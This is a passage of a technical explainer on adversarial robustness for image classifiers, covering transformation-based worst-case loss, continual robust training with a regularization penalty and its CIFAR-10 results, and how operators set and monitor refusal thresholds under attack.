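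In the worst-case loss used for adversarial training, the attacker chooses T separately for each image x, which can do far more damage than applying one T to every image. If a classifier is right on 19 of 20 versions of every image, and its failures are spread evenly over the versions, its error is 5% under any single T but 100% when the attacker chooses T for each image.

If the defender knows the set of transformations, minimising the largest average error on the training data is enough. The number of examples needed grows as

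$$\frac{V+\log(1/\delta)}{e^2}$$

where e is the permitted excess error and V is the VC dimension of the combined classifiers, each of which applies a transformation and then classifies the result. For a finite list, V grows at most in proportion to d plus the logarithm of the list's length. Going from 1,000 transformations to a million adds only about 10 to the base-2 logarithm.

For linear transformations, such as rotations and shifts, V is at most d. If a classifier starts by multiplying its input by a matrix W, rotating the image first is the same as using a different matrix. When W can be any matrix, as in a fully connected network, every combined classifier is therefore of the original type. Montasser and colleagues also list convolutional networks, but the first layer of such a network cannot be an arbitrary matrix, so the argument does not directly apply. For other combinations of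 classifiers and transformations, V can be arbitrarily large even when d is 1.

If the defender does not know which transformations matter, one proposal is to collect many and look for a classifier with low error on as many as possible. Suppose one classifier has errors of 1%, 1% and 49% under three transformations, and another has 49% under all three. Both have a worst case of 49%, but the first is more useful. This rule suits uncertainty about natural variation, such as which hospital will use a scanner, but an attacker facing the first classifier would choose the third transformation. The guarantee also covers only transformations that the defender has collected.

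### Updating after each new attack

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the defender learns of attacks one at a time. The defender first trains a network against the known attack, then briefly continues training the same network whenever a new attack appears. But the network can lose its protection against earlier attacks while learning to resist the latest one.

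To reduce this loss, they add λ times the following penalty to the adversarial loss:

$$R=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x_i)\|_2$$

Here h(x) is the list of scores for image x, and m is the number of training images. The penalty is large if an allowed change can move the scores far from those of the original image. It resembles variation regularization, which compares two altered images instead.

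The researchers prove that a network's losses under two attacks differ by at most a constant times the sum of the attacks' penalties, plus a term for sampling error. Each penalty is the average amount the attack can move the network's scores. If the constant is 1 and the penalties are 0.3 and 0.5, the losses differ by at most about 0.8. The bound holds even if neither attack's set of transformations contains the other's. But it compares two attacks on the same network, so it does not limit how much protection an update to the network can remove.

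The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and four attacks: changes of up to 0.5 in Euclidean distance, a kind of warp, changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, and recolouring. Initial training lasted 100 epochs, and each update lasted 10. During updates, the program picked one known attack for each batch of images, favouring those that currently caused the highest loss. The table shows accuracy after each stage when training included the penalty.

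| Latest attack added | Euclidean | Warp | Per-pixel | Recolouring | Worst known attack per image | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 69.84% | 48.23% | 34.00% | 65.46% | 69.84% | 17.17 |
| Warp | 59.18% | 65.14% | 15.36% | 63.31% | 55.83% | 3.47 |
| Per-pixel | 67.99% | 61.55% | 36.59% | 72.16% | 35.68% | 2.87 |
| Recolouring | 68.14% | 58.50% | 36.39% | 72.35% | 34.92% | 3.35 |

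The network kept most of its protection against earlier attacks. Without the penalty, the same sequence ended with 29.44% accuracy under the worst attack. Training only on the newest attack, also without the penalty, was much worse. An update for warps reduced accuracy under Euclidean changes from 69.70% to 45.45%, and a further update for per-pixel changes reduced accuracy under warps from 54.50% to 11.17%. After all four attacks, accuracy under the worst one was 2.49%.

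Dai and colleagues also trained new networks on all four attacks from scratch.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Worst of four attacks per image | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, worst attack for each image | 84.30% | 37.44% | 61.09 |
| From scratch, average over attacks | 87.77% | 30.39% | 51.55 |
| From scratch, one random attack per batch | 86.32% | 30.76% | 13.15 |
| Initial training and three updates, with the penalty | 87.62% | 34.92% | 26.86 |

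Updating took less than half as long as the most robust method and scored 2.5 points lower. It saves even more time for a defender who already has a trained network, because adding the fourth attack took only 3.35 hours. However, the penalty roughly doubled the initial training time, from 8.68 hours to 17.17, and training from scratch worked better than updating on CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Updating is therefore a quick repair, and a defender should still compare the updated network with a newly trained one periodically.

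### Exposure before the update

Dai and colleagues set a looser limit on the loss for a grace period after the defender discovers an attack, and a stricter limit afterwards. The attacker may have been using the attack long before the grace period starts.

An earlier update can make the network more vulnerable during this interval. In the experiment, adding warps reduced accuracy under per-pixel changes from 34.00% to 15.36%, where it stayed until the next update. If an attacker had sent 1,000 altered images an hour during that time, the network would have misclassified about 850 an hour, or roughly 2,400 over the 2.87 hours of training for the next update. If the defender had taken two weeks to notice the attack, the network would have misclassified about 284,000 images in those two weeks, so noticing attacks sooner would usually prevent more errors than training faster.

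The penalty gives some protection before an update, but not enough to rely on. In a separate test with 12 kinds of attack, a network trained only on Euclidean changes correctly classified 0.10% of images under the worst attack for each image, compared with 5.94% when the penalty was added. During initial training, random noise can replace the search for the largest score change. This takes less computation and also helped against unforeseen attacks. During updates, noise often lowered accuracy under the combined attacks.

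### Running the defence

An operator should compare the classifier's refusal rate on incoming inputs with its rate on held-out genuine ones. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the incoming rate can exceed the genuine rate by at most the total variation distance, which is the smallest share of genuine inputs that someone would have to replace to produce the incoming mixture. If the classifier refuses 2% of genuine inputs and 9% of incoming ones, at least 7% of the traffic has changed, apart from sampling error. A person has to investigate the cause, which may be an attack or something harmless, such as a new camera.

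Successful attacks are often among the inputs the classifier accepts, so people should also label a random sample of those. If 1% of accepted inputs are attacks, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. The operator should also look for clusters of near-identical inputs, follow up user complaints, and record how long each attack was in use before anyone noticed.

The operator can start setting the refusal rate by comparing the costs of errors and refusals. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) describes earlier work that gives each refusal a small fixed cost and tries to refuse where the classifier is inaccurate. If a wrong answer costs 20 times as much as a human review, the classifier should refuse any input with more than a 5% chance of error. But attackers can look for inputs that the classifier labels wrongly with high confidence,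 so its own error estimates are unreliable under attack. The operator should therefore test the threshold with attacks designed to cause errors and avoid refusal.

Review capacity also limits the refusal rate. A service that receives 100,000 emails a day and can review 1,000 should refuse well under 1% of genuine mail, because an attack will add more refusals. The operator must also decide what to do with refused emails when reviewers fall behind. Delivering them lets the attacker's emails through, but blocking them lets an attacker delay legitimate mail by flooding the queue. Refusals may also be more common for groups that are rare in the training data, so the operator should check each group's refusal rate.

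The operator should revise the declared set when someone confirms an attack that no permitted transformation can produce, or that takes a known transformation beyond its budget. For a new kind of attack, a developer has to write a program that reproduces it and train the classifier on it together with the earlier attacks. Before release, the developer should test the updated classifier against every earlier attack and some that were never part of training, since the update for warps more than halved accuracy under an attack that the network had not yet trained on. If the meaning of the labels changes, as when a new law redefines prohibited content, the training data needs relabelling, because both refusal and retraining depend on the old labels still being correct.
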